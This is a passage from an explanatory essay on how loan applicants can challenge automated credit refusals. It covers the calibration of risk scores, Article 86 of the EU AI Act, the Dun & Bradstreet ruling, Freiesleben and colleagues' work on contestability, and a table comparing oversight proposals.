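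Calibration doesn't help the applicant who was in hospital either. If 30 percent of people with three missed payments default, a prediction of 30 percent is calibrated for that group, even though it is too high for this applicant.

The right would also be costly to enforce, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. To find out, it could lend €2,000 each to 400 randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse. If 120 of them defaulted, the bank could lose up to €240,000, depending on how much it recovered and how much interest the others paid. Without such a test, it could check its score only on people it had already judged safe.

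Huq's proposal serves outcome fairness, and the power to sue makes whoever built or chose the system somewhat more accountable. Its weakness is that it refers to industry standards, because if every lender trains its system on the same flawed records, they all meet the standard. Huq presents the right as a provocative idea for further work, and there is no evidence from any jurisdiction of how courts would apply it.

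### Explanations and evidence for the applicant

An applicant with a hospital letter needs a way to make the bank consider it. Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask a deployer to explain the role certain high-risk systems played in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must affect them legally or in a similarly significant way, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 can apply even when an officer took a real part in the decision. But it only gives the applicant a right to an explanation and doesn't require the bank to change its answer.

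On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22) on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the GDPR entitles people in this position to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula isn't enough, because people can't be expected to understand it. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests. Credit agencies can therefore no longer refuse to explain their method just by calling it secret, as SCHUFA had tried to do.

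Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the usual explanations don't give people enough information to overturn a decision. They distinguish contesting a decision from recourse, which means changing one's circumstances to get a better result next time. For example, advising a refused applicant to pay off a debt helps with recourse, but it assumes the refusal was correct.

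Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. This seems absurd, and it may well reveal a mistake in the model, but only somewhere near the applicant's case. The model could still be right that this applicant won't repay. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for three common explanation methods, even when the applicant's intuitions about lending are correct. They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing the model's decision.

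One reason to review a decision is that equally good models disagree about it. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they build a model, and different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but disagree about individuals. If 60 of 100 such models would refuse the applicant and 40 would approve, then either 40 or 60 of them are wrong, depending on which decision the data warrant. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40 percent chance of being wrong about this person. That is a good reason for the bank to look again, though it doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong. Agreement proves little either, because 100 models that all ignore why payments were missed might all refuse someone who missed them while in hospital.

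A bank may also use incorrect data, such as a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. To find such mistakes, applicants need to see the information the bank used. They should be able to enter corrected values and see whether the result changes.

Freiesleben and colleagues call evidence like the hospital letter overruling evidence, meaning relevant information that the model never considered. They prove that an ideal model makes no more errors on average when it considers additional evidence. A real bank probably has no model that shows how much a hospital stay should change the prediction, so the applicant has to argue for how much it should count, either with a person or with a system that can assess the letter.

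Contestability serves accountability most directly, because the bank has to answer for a particular refusal. It also serves procedural fairness and improves outcomes for people who object successfully. It needn't be expensive. If 30 of 600 refused applicants object each day and each objection takes 20 minutes, two officers can handle them all, whereas spending six minutes reviewing every refused applicant's file would require eight. Training alternative models and letting applicants test different values would cost more and might expose business secrets, but Freiesleben and colleagues argue that without the evidence these provide, the right to contest risks becoming meaningless.

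The savings come from the 570 applicants who don't object, some of whom will have been wrongly refused. A bank could discourage more applicants from objecting by making the process tedious. The argument also assumes that both sides want an accurate decision, and it doesn't specify who should supply evidence or mediate when they don't. Its support is mainly theoretical, so it can't show how many real applicants would succeed.

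Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all three kinds of evidence. However, an applicant has no Article 22 right to contest a decision if an officer took a real part in it. A 2023 EU directive on consumer credit narrows this gap by requiring member states to let consumers obtain an explanation, give their views and request a review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data.

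### The same loan under each proposal

In each version below, the applicant has a low score because of three payments missed during a hospital stay.

| Proposal | What happens | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired oversight | An officer has six minutes, reads the hospital letter and records an opinion before seeing the score | Outcome fairness |
| Institutional oversight | The bank may use the score only after a regulator has published the evidence for it, consulted the public and approved it | Legitimacy |
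| Institutionalised distrust | Three officers vote separately on the refusal, and an auditor whom the bank did not choose checks their record | Accountability |
| Well-calibrated machine decision | The system decides alone, and the applicant can sue if its data are flawed or its predictions are wrong for a group | Outcome fairness |
| Contestability | The applicant sees the data behind the refusal and sends the letter, and the bank has to reconsider and reply | Accountability |
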